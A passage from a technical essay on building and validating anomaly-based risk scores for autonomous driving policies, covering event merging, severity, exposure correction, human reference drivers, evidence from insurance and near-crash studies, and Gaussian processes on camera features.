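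The premise gives a team better grounds to investigate a flagged moment than to conclude what went wrong. The team can also test the premise by tracing a random sample of flagged moments to their causes and counting how many come from a real error. It can then introduce known faults, such as a blurred camera, and count how many the monitor flags.

### From frames to events

At ten frames per second, one second of hard braking can produce ten flagged frames, but it is one mistake. Counting frames would therefore make the measured frequency of mistakes depend on the camera's frame rate.

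Suppose eight consecutive frames have standardised residuals of 2.1, 3.4, 4.1, 2.9, 3.6, 3.2, 2.4 and 1.8, and the threshold is 3. Four frames are above it, in two runs of two. Joining only consecutive flagged frames gives two events, although the dip to 2.9 is probably noise. A gap rule fixes this by merging flagged frames that are less than, say, one second apart. Alternatively, an event can start when the residual passes 3 and end only when it falls below 2.

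A gap that is too long can cause the opposite error by merging separate events, such as a missed stop sign and a swerve at the next junction. In the car-following data described earlier, residuals stayed positively correlated for up to 5 seconds, so any gap from half a second to 5 seconds is defensible. If two policies swap ranks as the gap varies within that range, their order depends on the merging rule rather than on how they drive.

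Lee and colleagues leave event merging to future work and thin their data instead. They keep about one reading in eight on average, which reduces 311,381 readings to 38,219 and removes most of the correlation between neighbouring readings. Thinning makes a statistical model easier to fit, but it can lose short events. If an extreme lasts five readings and the analysis keeps every eighth, the chance of catching it is five in eight.

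### Measuring severity

The simplest measure of an event's severity is its peak excess over the threshold, which in the eight-frame example is 4.1 − 3 = 1.1 standard deviations. Another measure adds up the excess over time. The four flagged frames exceed the threshold by 0.4, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.2 standard deviations and last a tenth of a second each, so the total is 0.23 standard deviation-seconds. If a brief jolt and a long drift reach the same peak, they are equally severe by the first measure, but the drift is more severe by the second.

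Both are measured in standard deviations, so they depend on how much safe drivers vary. In the earlier steering example, an excess of 2 means one degree on the motorway and four degrees in the car park. That adjustment is in the right direction, since small errors matter more at speed, but it may not be the right size.

Lee and colleagues define severity by rarity. They summarise forward acceleration over several time scales, pool the results from all 40 trips, and fit two bell curves to the ordinary readings, which make up about 95% of the total. They divide the rest into nine layers, four for braking and five for accelerating. A layer that contains a share π of all readings receives a weight proportional to (1/π)^γ, with γ = 1.7. The most extreme braking layer holds 0.071% of the readings and the mildest 1.591%, so a reading in the extreme layer counts about 200 times as much. The trip's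 score is the sum over layers of weight times rate:

score = Σ wₘ λₘ

where λₘ is the rate at which the trip's readings fall in layer m.

The drowsy motorway trip shows why they wanted such weights. With the threshold at the lowest 0.5% of that driver's accelerations, the normal trip had 41 flagged readings and the drowsy trip had 31, so a simple count ranks the normal trip as riskier. With the threshold at the lowest 0.05%, the normal trip had none and the drowsy trip had 7.

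They then tested how well different scores separate normal trips from aggressive and drowsy ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of risky and normal trips classified correctly, was 72.6% with a single total count, 75.0% with separate counts for each layer, and 88.2% with severity weights. When they held out all of one driver's trips at a time, the three figures were 76.0%, 76.0% and 91.3%.

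The gain is large, but the test favours the weighted score because the researchers chose γ to maximise balanced accuracy on this dataset and fitted the layers to all 40 trips, including those they later used for testing. The labels also record how the drivers were told to behave, not crashes. The study is decent evidence that extremes carry information that a count misses, but it only weakly supports any particular set of weights.

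Severity can instead describe how close an event came to causing harm. The Waterloo thesis *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation* builds a score for end-to-end driving from the time to an incident, the distance and the impact. By this definition, a small swerve beside a cyclist is more severe than a large one on an empty road. The measure needs reliable positions for everything nearby, which a simulator can supply exactly but a real car has to estimate.

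### Dividing by exposure

A policy that drives further will collect more events, so the score needs a measure of exposure, usually distance or time. These two measures can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy has 20 events in 1,000 km on motorways at an average of 100 km/h, and another has 30 events in 1,000 km of city traffic at 25 km/h. The motorway policy has fewer events per kilometre, but it drove for only 10 hours while the city policy drove for 40, so it has more events per hour (2 compared with 0.75).

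The GP raises few alarms in unfamiliar contexts, so if kilometres driven there stay in the denominator, a policy can improve its score by driving where the monitor can't assess it. The score should therefore cover only the distance with an adequate knowledge score, and the report should give the remaining distance alongside it.

Short tests have another problem. A policy with no events in 250 km has an observed rate of zero, but nobody should conclude that its true rate is zero. Lee and colleagues estimate each layer's rate as

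λ = (α + N) / (β + E)

where N is the number of readings in the layer, E is the exposure, and α and β describe what other trips would lead one to expect. The same formula works for events. With α = 2 and β = 500 km, the starting estimate is 4 events per 1,000 km. After 250 km without an event it falls to 2.7, and after 5,000 km without one it falls to 0.36.

The formula combines past driving with new driving, so a driver's accumulated score can fall even after a trip that is riskier than normal. One of the Spanish drivers had an accumulated score of 14.98 (in units of 10⁻⁴) after two normal trips and a very aggressive one. He then made a drowsy trip that scored 8.64 on its own, higher than any normal trip on that road, and his accumulated score fell to 12.87. With a driving policy, a software update may also change how the policy drives, so the old version's record is useful evidence about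 the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike.

### Subtracting the false alarms

Even when the driving is faultless, a perfectly calibrated GP flags about 97 frames an hour. These frames exceed the threshold by 0.28 standard deviations on average, so the expected total excess is just over 27 standard deviations per hour. A fair risk score subtracts this amount.

Real models are rarely that well calibrated. *Assessing Driving Risk Through Unsupervised Detection of Anomalies* fitted a hidden Markov model, which represents driving as switches between unseen states, to the same Spanish trips and then flagged residuals beyond three standard deviations. Exact calibration would flag 0.27% of residuals, but on the normal trips of two drivers, the share ranged from zero to 0.83% depending on the signal. As with the alarm threshold, held-out safe drives give a better baseline, provided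 they go through the whole procedure, including the merging rule.

Suppose the policy has 40 events per 1,000 km and safe drivers have 30, and 25 events in each count are false alarms that even a calibrated model would produce. Subtracting the false alarms leaves 15 events for the policy and 5 for safe drivers. The difference is still 10, but the ratio rises from 1.3 to 3. Reporting a ratio therefore requires an accurate false-alarm rate, while a difference is less sensitive to it.

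The difference is also less certain than either count. If both counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events at a steady rate, and each comes from 1,000 km, the difference has a standard deviation of √(40 + 30), or 8.4, so an excess of 10 could easily be due to chance. Chance will also sometimes make corrected scores negative, and rounding these up to zero would make safe policies look worse on average than they are.

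### Comparing over the same roads

A policy and its human reference have usually driven in different places. In this invented example, the policy has a lower event rate than safe drivers on both types of road but a higher rate overall.

| Events per 1,000 km | Motorway | City | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (20% motorway, 80% city) | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| Safe drivers (80% motorway, 20% city) | 12 | 70 | 23.6 |

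The remedy is to calculate the safe drivers' rate for the policy's mix of roads, which would be 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 70 = 58.4. The policy's rate of 50 is better than that.

Two types of road are far too few for real use, since events can concentrate on particular stretches. *Spatial risk modelling of behavioural hotspots* (2020), another Limerick paper, used about 270,000 km of driving by young people in Ireland. It located hotspots with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump at each event on a map and adds the bumps together. It then planned routes for automated cars to minimise their exposure to the hotspots. Avoiding hotspots may well reduce risk, but it also improves a policy's raw score without any change in its driving. A score for the policy should therefore adjust for location, while a score for a whole taxi service might reasonably give credit for route choice.

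Finer contexts make the comparison fairer but leave fewer kilometres in each. Some combinations, such as snow on a rural road at night, may have no safe human records to compare the policy with.

### Two policies with the same total

Suppose that, after all these corrections, policy A averages 40 events of severity 0.5 per 1,000 km, and policy B averages 4 events of severity 5 over the same distance. The simplest risk score, frequency times severity, is 20 for both policies, so it can't distinguish between them.

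A compound Poisson model shows how they differ. The number of events N follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and each event adds its own severity X to the total. The total then has

mean = λ E[X] and variance = λ E[X²]

where E[X] is the average severity and E[X²] the average squared severity. With fixed severities, A's variance is 40 × 0.25 = 10 and B's is 4 × 25 = 100. Their standard deviations are 3.2 and 10.

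| Over 1,000 km | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 20 | 20 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 10 |
| Chance of a total of 30 or more | 0.2% | 21% |
| Chance of a total of 10 or less | 0.04% | 24% |
| Expected events of severity above 3 | 0 | 4 |

B is far more likely than A to have a very bad 1,000 km. It is also far more likely to pass a short test by luck, because its total would be half the expected value or less in nearly a quarter of 1,000 km tests. B therefore needs more test driving than A before anyone can rely on its score.

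The last row of the table is a tail measure, a number that describes only the worst events. It separates the two policies, although someone has to choose the cut-off of 3. A report could instead give frequency and average severity as two numbers, 40 and 0.5 for A, and 4 and 5 for B. This takes no extra work and would help engineers, who would probably look for a persistent flaw in A's ordinary control and for a few specific situations that B handles badly. But the average can hide an extreme event, since a policy with 39 events of severity 0.4 and one of 4.4 also has 40 events averaging 0.5. Reporting a tail measure alongside frequency and average severity would reveal that event.

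An analyst who needs a single number can raise each severity to a power before adding. Squaring gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 100. Lee and colleagues' weights have a similar effect because they rise steeply with rarity. The power is an assumption about how quickly harm grows with the size of a deviation. Harm plausibly grows more than proportionally, since a car that strays 20 centimetres within its lane usually does no harm, while one that strays 2 metres may hit something. Finding the right power requires crash data, and without that calibration the score is not a crash probability.

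The standard deviations in the table are correct only if events are independent. If A's events come in bursts of four, for example at roadworks, A has 10 bursts of severity 2 per 1,000 km. The expected total is still 20, but the variance is 10 × 2² = 40, and the standard deviation doubles to 6.3. One safeguard is to resample whole drives from the test record many times, recompute the score each time, and report the spread.

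### Which human drivers?

The last choice is whose driving counts as normal. Ryan and colleagues compare their network with "safe human driving". The Limerick thesis *Emerging autonomous vehicle risks* (2020) proposes measuring automated cars against a particular risk group of human drivers, so an insurer can check whether a car drives more like its low-risk or high-risk customers. In *Assessing Driving Risk Through Unsupervised Detection of Anomalies*, normal driving can mean what is common either in one driver's history or across the population. A policy's own history can reveal a sudden change after an update, but it is a poor standard of safety because a policy that always follows too closely would count as normal.

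The difference between average and attentive drivers is easy to underestimate. Suppose 80% of drivers on a motorway follow the car ahead at an average gap of 2 seconds and 20% at an average of 1 second, with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds in each group. Across all drivers, the mean gap is 1.8 seconds and the standard deviation is 0.5 seconds.

| Policy's gap | z against all drivers | z against attentive drivers |
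|---|---|---|
| 0.9 seconds | −1.8 | −3.7 |
| 3 seconds | 2.4 | 3.3 |

A policy that follows at 0.9 seconds raises no alarm at a threshold of 3 when compared with the whole population, because tailgaters have pulled the average towards it and widened the range of normal behaviour. Attentive drivers are the better reference here, but they are hard to identify. Crashes are rare, so a clean record over a few thousand kilometres is weak evidence of safety. The selection has to use other evidence, such as video of whether drivers keep their eyes on the road.

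The stricter reference also flags the policy that follows at 3 seconds, even though that policy has more time to stop. A two-sided score penalises it for being more careful than people are. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* describes the generalised surrogate safety measure, which avoids this by learning the distribution of spacing between vehicles in each context and counting a gap as risky only when it is unusually small.

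One-sided scoring works when the dangerous direction is known in advance. Steering has no such direction, and even slow driving, though usually cautious, can be dangerous in fast traffic. In these cases, reviewers could examine a sample of flagged events and judge whether the policy had a safe reason for its action. This review brings back the outside standard that the GP was supposed to replace, but only for the sample. Without the review, the score measures resemblance to human drivers, and a developer who optimises for it would train the policy to copy human habits, including those that a machine with faster reactions doesn't need.

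The reference also has to change with the driver population and the traffic. *How Much Is Too Much?* (2025) criticises risk-detection methods that use fixed thresholds and assume that behaviour is the same across drivers and over time, because this can raise both false alarms and misses. Bogdoll and colleagues expect models of how other road users behave to become outdated as automated vehicles spread. A GP fitted to today's motorways would then be based on gaps and merging manoeuvres that suit nearby human drivers, and could flag a policy for adapting correctly to automated vehicles. Updating the reference solves that problem but makes scores from different years hard to compare, unless the team also rescores the old drives against the new reference.

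## Do high anomaly scores predict crashes?

A risk score built from anomalies measures how far a policy departs from its human reference. To count as a measure of safety, it must also predict crashes. The direct test takes the score from one period of driving, counts crashes in the next, and checks whether high scorers crash more often than their exposure and driving conditions would lead one to expect. As a regression,

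log(expected crashes) = α + log(km driven) + effects of context + β × score

where the context includes road type, traffic and time of day. The score passes if β is positive and the full model predicts the crashes of new drivers better than the same model without the score.

The order of the two periods matters because a collision is itself an extreme deceleration. A score that covers the crash trip may be high only because of the crash, which would be detection rather than prediction.

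Exposure matters just as much. Suppose half of a fleet's rentals last 10 trips and half last 60, every trip has the same 0.1% chance of a crash, and anomaly levels are random. Each rental's score is the level of its most anomalous trip. A long rental then has a higher score than a short one 60 times in 70, and is about six times as likely to include a crash. The score separates rentals with crashes from the rest with an AUROC of 0.63, although it contains no information about how anyone drove.

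### A test on insurance claims

*Assessing driving risk through unsupervised detection of anomalies in telematics time series* (Chan, Badescu and Lin, 2025) compared anomalies with real insurance claims. Its hidden Markov model has 20 states, such as cruising or braking into a left turn. Each state has its own distribution of speed, longitudinal acceleration (speeding up and slowing down) and lateral acceleration (turning). The cars' loggers skip readings that change little, so consecutive readings may be one second apart or fifty. The model therefore runs in continuous time. A matrix Q holds the rates of switching between states, and the matrix exponential exp(QΔ) gives the switching probabilities over a gap of Δ seconds.

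For each reading y, the model computes a pseudo-residual z:

u = P(Y ≤ y | earlier readings in the trip), z = Φ⁻¹(u)

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If the model fits, z behaves like the standardised residual of a calibrated GP. Suppose acceleration averages 0 when cruising, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second squared, and −2 when braking, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The car now slows at 1.5 metres per second squared. If the earlier readings imply a 10% chance that the driver is braking, u is 0.073 and z is −1.45, which is unremarkable. If they imply a chance of 0.1%, z is −3.2. A trip's anomaly index is the share of its readings with |z| of at least 3, and each trip has one index for speed and one for each direction of acceleration.

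Chan and colleagues first tried the index on five of the six drivers in the Spanish dataset described earlier. Each driver's two aggressive trips had the highest index for longitudinal acceleration. Drowsy driving was harder to detect. On the motorway, three of the five drivers had a lower index when acting drowsy than when driving normally. Nobody crashed in that experiment, so the main test used car rentals in Australia, 1,678 with an at-fault claim and 16,495 with no claim.

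In one analysis, Chan and colleagues tried to identify the trip on which each crash happened, since a claim gives only a date. A commercial crash detector, which uses accelerometer thresholds and then checks changes in speed, had already matched 94 claims to a trip. For each of these claims, the researchers fitted a separate model to all the trips within a day of the reported date, 1,765 trips in total. On average, 1.82% of lateral readings were outliers on the crash trips, against 0.16% on the others. The longitudinal figures were 1.34% and 0.16%. Outliers in speed were no more common on crash trips. Classifiers based on the three indices reached AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.86, and the best ranked the crash trip first in 53% of cases.

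This helps an insurer find the crash trip, but it doesn't show that the driving beforehand gave any warning, because the crash itself may have produced many of the outliers. The detector had also picked these 94 trips for their extreme accelerometer readings. It missed the crashes in more than 90% of the claims, so the sample leaves those claims out.

The other analysis tried to identify which rentals had a claim. A single model, trained on three days of driving from each of 100 rentals, scored every trip in the whole dataset. Logistic regressions then used the indices to predict claims, with these results across four versions of the training set:

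| Predictors | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Highest trip index in each rental | 0.68–0.70 |
| Highest index and eight upper percentiles | 0.72–0.75 |
| The same, plus the number of trips | 0.77–0.79 |

The telematics company that supplied the data had a benchmark of 0.65, so the improvement could be commercially valuable. But the indices cover each rental from start to finish, including the crash trip, so again the score isn't based only on driving before the crash.

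Exposure could also explain much of the result. In one training version, the highest longitudinal index averaged 30% in rentals with claims and 17% in those without. But the index averaged over single trips was slightly lower in the claim group, at 0.44% against 0.53%. Chan and colleagues suggest that a single very anomalous trip is enough to cause an accident. The same pattern would appear if rentals with claims were simply longer, as in the example of 10 and 60 trips. Rental lengths vary a lot, with a median of one month and a mean of two. None of the three regressions uses the number of trips alone as a baseline for the anomaly index.

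A reanalysis could settle both doubts by excluding all trips from the day before the reported crash onwards, shortening claim-free rentals to similar lengths, and comparing the result with a trips-only model. Until then, the study provides good evidence that the index detects crashes, but weak evidence that it predicts them.

### Negative coefficients in the claims model

If anomalies are dangerous, a higher percentile of the anomaly index should raise the probability of a claim. In the regression that includes the number of trips, 12 of the 27 coefficients are negative, and six of those are statistically significant at the 5% level.

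| Percentile of trip index | Speed | Longitudinal | Lateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th | −83.2* | 36.2* | 51.8* |
| 95th | 20.7 | −36.0* | −24.9 |
| 97th | 64.5 | 9.1 | 71.0* |
| 97.5th | −63.9 | −17.9 | −65.0* |
| 98th | 22.2 | 29.7* | 2.2 |
| 98.5th | 16.8 | 2.3 | −25.7 |
| 99th | 30.2* | −22.5* | −4.6 |
| 99.5th | −24.7* | 8.3* | 6.1* |
| Maximum | −2.4* | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| Sum | −19.8 | 9.0 | 12.2 |

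The coefficient of −22.5 describes how the odds of a claim fall when the 99th percentile of longitudinal anomalies rises and the other percentiles stay the same. This hardly ever happens, because neighbouring percentiles rise and fall together. In a rental with fewer than 200 trips, the 99.5th percentile and the maximum are equal. With 33 trips or fewer, the 97th percentile and the six predictors above it are all equal.

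When two predictors are nearly identical, a regression can estimate the sum of their coefficients well but not how that sum divides between them. If the true coefficients are both 10, it may estimate 60 and −40 and predict almost equally well. The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures this problem and equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one predictor's variation that the other predictors explain. Two predictors with a correlation of 0.99 have a VIF of about 50, which makes the standard errors of their coefficients about seven times as large as they would be without the correlation. *Driving Risk Assessment Using Near-Miss Events Based on Panel Poisson Regression* (Sun, Bi and colleagues, 2021) checked that every predictor had a VIF below 5 before fitting its model.

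A significant negative coefficient can still be informative. For example, a positive weight on the 99.5th percentile and a negative weight on the 99th may together measure how steeply the tail rises. But the sign of either weight alone doesn't show the effect of more anomalous driving.

The sums are easier to interpret. If the index entered the model as a proportion, as its definition suggests, a rise of one percentage point in all nine values multiplies the odds of a claim by about 1.09 for longitudinal anomalies, 1.13 for lateral anomalies and 0.82 for speed anomalies. Chan and colleagues conclude that larger percentiles generally raise the claim probability, which is consistent with the sums for the two accelerations but not with the sum for speed. None of this affects the AUROC, which depends on the model's combined prediction.

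### Why the largest residual did better than the average

Extreme values were also more informative than averages in a study of freeway traffic. Lyu, Fu and Bayen (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models*, used public NGSIM vehicle trajectories from a 640-metre stretch of the US 101 freeway. They cut the recordings into 28,982 five-second scenes with seven vehicles each. A neural network took the first half of each scene as input and predicted the second half. The residual for each vehicle and time step was the position error in metres plus half the speed error in metres per second.

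They then compared several ways of reducing these residuals to one number per scene, and passed the number to an isolation forest, an algorithm that rates a case as anomalous if a few random splits of the data are enough to isolate it. To check whether anomalous scenes were dangerous, they correlated the ratings with five surrogate safety measures:

| Surrogate measure | Correlation using largest residual | Correlation using average residual |
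|---|---|---|
| Harsh closing ratio | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Variability of relative speed | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Sideways movement | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Smallest gap ahead | −0.16 | −0.12 |
| Shortest time to collision | −0.24 | −0.09 |

Negative correlations are expected in the last two rows because small gaps and short times to collision are dangerous. The largest residual did better than the average on everything except sideways movement. Lyu and colleagues suggest that many dangerous events are short spikes. The second half of a scene contains 7 × 25 = 175 residuals. If each is normally about 1, and one vehicle brakes so suddenly that its residual reaches 6 for half a second, the average rises only from 1 to 1.14, while the largest rises from 1 to 6. But a brief tracking error produces the same spike. The researchers removed scenes in which a vehicle jumped more than 10 metres between frames, but smaller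 errors remain in the data.

Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 10% of the variation in ranks. Some of that correlation may also arise because harsh closing involves a sudden change in speed, which is hard to predict and so produces a large residual whether or not anyone was in danger. The method flagged 2,832 scenes, including 388 that neither a time-to-collision rule nor a simpler anomaly detector had flagged. Lyu and colleagues regard these 388 as subtler risks, and show one in which a car drifts sideways and the driver behind brakes abruptly, but without crash outcomes they could equally be false alarms.

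### Near-crashes as evidence

Near-crashes, in which someone avoids a collision by braking or swerving hard, are the usual compromise between surrogate measures and real crashes. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study recorded 100 vehicles for a year, over about 2 million miles. Its crashes and near-crashes have become a standard test set for risk scores. Researchers often pool crashes and near-crashes because there are too few crashes to use alone.

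Pooling near-crashes with crashes assumes that the same driving leads to both. But a near-crash requires someone to react in time, and many crashes happen because nobody did. Suppose one driver follows closely but stays alert, gets into 20 sudden conflicts a year and avoids a crash in 99% of them. Another looks at a phone, gets into 5 and avoids a crash in 90%. The first driver can expect 19.8 near-crashes and 0.2 crashes a year, and the second 4.5 near-crashes and 0.5 crashes. Ranking the drivers by near-crashes would wrongly make the first look more likely to crash.

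The problem is worse when a "near-miss" is only a reading past a threshold. Sun and colleagues scored 182 vehicles in China from six days of data, counting speeds over 100 km/h, braking at over 90 km/h, and acceleration or deceleration beyond 6 metres per second squared. They had no claims or crash records, so they could not test whether their five risk levels, which rank vehicles by these counts, predict crashes. Context also affects the counts. Other things equal, vehicles whose average speed was one standard deviation higher had about half as many harsh accelerations, perhaps because they spent more time on open roads.

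### Rare but safe, common but dangerous

*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* argues that rare states can be safe and common ones dangerous. This is the main objection to anomaly scores, and it would remain even with perfect crash records. In a rental-car example from Chan and colleagues, one person makes most of the trips and a second person makes only one. The second person's trip may be flagged even though it was driven more carefully.

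Anomalous moments can be far riskier than ordinary ones and still account for a minority of conflicts, because they are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 moments are anomalous and 5% of those lead to a conflict, while only 0.1% of the other 9,900 do. An anomalous moment is then 50 times as risky, but the anomalies account for 5 conflicts and the ordinary moments for about 10. A monitor that flagged every anomaly and nothing else would miss about two-thirds of the conflicts.

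How much this matters in practice depends on the anomaly. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* tested whether different scores could warn of a crash or near-crash in the seconds before it. It compared the generalised surrogate safety measure, the small-gap score described earlier, with three formulas based on relative motion and a neural network trained on the outcomes of real events. The figures below are the average share of safe sequences without a false alarm, across thresholds that catch 90 to 100% of dangerous ones. A random score would get 5%.

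| Score | 100-Car crashes and near-crashes | SHRP2 crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision, in two dimensions | 80% | 52% |
| Time advantage | 84% | 44% |
| Emergency index | 84% | 45% |
| Unusually small gap | 83% | 77% |
| Network trained on event outcomes | 97% | 86% |

SHRP2 is a larger naturalistic driving study, and the outcome-trained network was not trained on any of its data. The anomaly score was no better than the formulas on the first dataset but far better on SHRP2, which is evidence that unusual closeness precedes collisions. This is a favourable case for anomaly scores, though, because this one counts only deviations in the direction known to be dangerous.

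But detecting danger was easier in the 100-Car test than it would be in real driving. The researchers excluded safe sequences with decelerations above 1.5 metres per second squared, which removed many of the unusual but harmless moments that cause false alarms. Also, 180 of the 309 sequences were dangerous. At a threshold that caught 90% of these, about 97% of the anomaly score's warnings were correct, which implies false alarms on roughly 4% of safe sequences. If only one sequence in 1,000 were dangerous, the same error rates would make about 2% of warnings correct.

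### Labels based on consequences

The outcome-trained network avoids the objection by learning what danger looks like from events that ended badly. Nobody can assign a crash probability to every frame, so it learns from pairs in which one frame is assumed to be riskier than the other. A frame close to impact outranks an earlier one in the same conflict, a frame from a conflict outranks one from normal driving, and a frame with an artificially reduced gap outranks the original. Training adjusts the risk function R so that

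P(frame 1 is riskier than frame 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂)))

is high for the frame labelled riskier. When the researchers used such pairs to fine-tune the small-gap score instead, its result on the 100-Car data rose only from 82.8% to 83.2%. A measure of unusual spacing apparently can't express most of what the network learned.

Simulation can supply many more drives that end badly. Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025) used simulated drives to build a detector in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. The researchers added varying amounts of noise to an expert driving policy, ranked the resulting drives from worst to best, and trained a network to give better drives a higher total reward. They then trained the detector on segments of varying length from drives labelled by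 whether they ended in a hazard, so that it learned to recognise trouble well before the end.

The detector reached an AUROC of 0.90 in experiments on more than 14,000 simulated drives. Although it learned from consequences, this figure measures how well it agrees with rules for unusual driving, not how well it predicts crashes. Bastola and colleagues labelled the drives by rules for zigzagging, sudden braking, sharp turns, frequent lane changes and tailgating. The rule for sharp turns uses a lateral acceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared, which they chose from research on passenger discomfort.

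Simulated endings may also transfer poorly to real roads. When the comparison-based network trained only on simulated pairs, its score on the real data fell to about 20%. Adding simulated pairs to a small set of real ones raised the score from 71% to about 84%, but the benefit almost disappeared when there was plenty of real data.

### Does evidence about human drivers apply to policies?

All the real crashes in these studies happened to human drivers. Some of the evidence should also apply to a driving policy, because a small gap at high speed leaves little room to stop and sudden braking surprises the driver behind, whether a person or a policy is driving. Evidence that a score detects imminent physical danger is therefore the most likely to apply to a policy.

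Evidence that a score identifies bad human drivers is less likely to carry over to driving policies. An aggressive or tired person plausibly drives erratically in many situations, so odd driving on one trip may help predict driving on the next. A policy can have much narrower faults, driving smoothly for thousands of kilometres and failing only at a railway crossing, as in the Tesla incident described earlier. Conversely, a policy with slightly jerky steering may produce many anomalies unrelated to its rare serious errors. Bastola and colleagues do study software drivers, but they use a simulated expert with added noise, which probably fails differently from a trained network that misreads a scene.

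There are also too few policies to repeat the insurance study. Chan and colleagues could compare more than 18,000 rentals, but a thousand cars running the same software are in effect one driver. With ten policies, the correlation between score and crash rate would have to exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, even if the crash rates were known exactly. A company could instead test whether the roads where its policy behaves most unusually this month have more crashes per kilometre next month. This would help engineers learn whether anomalies indicate where that policy is more likely to crash, but it wouldn't show that a policy with a lower score is safer than one with a higher score.

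In supervised cars, the human driver prevents many potential crashes by taking over. The crash count therefore depends on the driver's alertness as well as the policy's faults, and a dangerous policy with attentive drivers may have no crashes. A test of the anomaly score on such a fleet would have to include the takeovers, and reviewers or simulations would have to judge which ones prevented a collision.

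## What stands in for a Gaussian process when the input is camera video?

The Gaussian process (GP) in the earlier sections works from a few numbers, such as speed and road curvature, so it can't take account of a ball in the road that the policy's cameras record. Adding the video to its inputs is difficult because GPs need a great deal of computation when there are many frames, and their kernels need a measure of similarity that raw pixels don't provide.

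Exact Gaussian processes need a lot of memory and computation because the kernel matrix has an entry for every pair of training points. An hour of driving at 10 frames a second gives 36,000 points and a matrix of 1.3 billion entries, which fills about 10 GB in double precision. A good workstation can hold that. A hundred hours would need about 100 TB, and exact inference would take a million times as long because its running time grows with the cube of the number of points. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) puts the practical limit for exact GPs at about 10,000 points, which is about 17 minutes of driving at this frame rate.

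Comparing images pixel by pixel can be misleading, even when the images are small. Suppose a greyscale image is 160 pixels wide and 80 high, with brightness from 0 to 255. If a distant pedestrian covers 75 pixels and changes each by 100, the squared distance between the images with and without the pedestrian is 75 × 100² = 750,000. If a cloud instead darkens all 12,800 pixels by 10, the squared distance is 12,800 × 10² = 1,280,000. An ordinary kernel applied to the pixels would therefore register the cloud as the larger change, although only the pedestrian is a reason to brake.

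### Inducing points

Engineers can cut the cost with inducing points, a small set of m artificial inputs that summarise the n recorded ones. The GP compares each frame with these m points instead of with every other frame, which amounts to replacing the full kernel matrix with

Kₙₙ ≈ Kₙₘ Kₘₘ⁻¹ Kₘₙ

where Kₙₘ holds the kernel values between the frames and the inducing points. Training moves the inducing points around to maximise a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, so they end up where the function needs the most detail.

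The number of operations falls from about n³ to about nm² + m³. With n = 36,000 frames and m = 500 inducing points, that is 9 billion operations instead of 47 trillion (ignoring constant factors), or about 5,000 times fewer. The largest remaining matrix takes 144 MB. *Gaussian Processes for Big Data* (2013) extended the method to millions of points with stochastic variational inference, which updates the model from small batches of data.

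Whether 500 points are enough depends mostly on the number of input variables. *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression* (Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2020) proves that, for the squared-exponential kernel and n Gaussian-distributed inputs in D dimensions, a number of inducing points proportional to (log n)ᴰ is enough. Ignoring the constant factor, 36,000 frames need about 10 points in one dimension, 1,150 in three and 127,000 in five, which is more than the number of frames. This is an upper bound, and real driving data may need far fewer. Still, inducing points suit a handful of context variables much better than 12,800 pixels, and they don't solve the problem of the cloud and the pedestrian.

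### A GP on learned features

To get a better measure of similarity, researchers let a neural network f turn each image into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and apply an ordinary kernel k̄ to those:

k(x, x′) = k̄(f(x), f(x′))

In deep kernel learning, training adjusts the neural network and the Gaussian process together, so two scenes that call for the same steering can end up close together in the network's feature space even if one is cloudy.

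However, the same training can make the GP's uncertainty estimates unreliable. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, trace the problem to the penalty term in the marginal likelihood, ½ log |K + σ²I|, which shrinks when features move closer together. Suppose both drivers in the earlier two-record example had steered the same way. With the records one length scale apart, the determinant is 12.2. If the network maps both records to the same point, the determinant drops to 2.1, and the log marginal likelihood rises by 0.9 from the penalty term alone. Training therefore favours a network that discards every difference it doesn't need to predict the recorded actions.

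The result is feature collapse, in which unfamiliar scenes are mapped to the same features as familiar ones and the GP assigns them low predictive variance. For example, if steering in the training data depended only on the lane markings, a flooded road with visible markings could have the same features as a dry one. Its predictive variance would then be low and its knowledge score close to 1, even though the recordings contained no road like it.

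Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated this by training models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and checking whether they were less certain about photographs of house numbers. One deep-kernel method's uncertainty separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance, a failure that its 93.6% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images would not have revealed.

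### Networks that preserve distance

The remedy is to limit how much the network can distort distances. A bi-Lipschitz network satisfies

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖

for some positive constants L₁ and L₂. The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound prevents tiny changes in the image from causing huge jumps in the features. Engineers approximate this with residual layers, which output x + g(x) rather than g(x), and with spectral normalisation, which caps the factor c by which g can stretch distances. Each layer then multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c.

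Van Amersfoort and colleagues combined such a network with an inducing-point GP and called the result DUE. They compared it with SNGP, an earlier method that also puts a GP on a distance-preserving network, on the same test with house numbers:

| Method | AUROC | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no GP | 0.932 | 1 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 1 |
| DUE | 0.958 | 1 |
| Ensemble of five ordinary networks | 0.967 | 5 |

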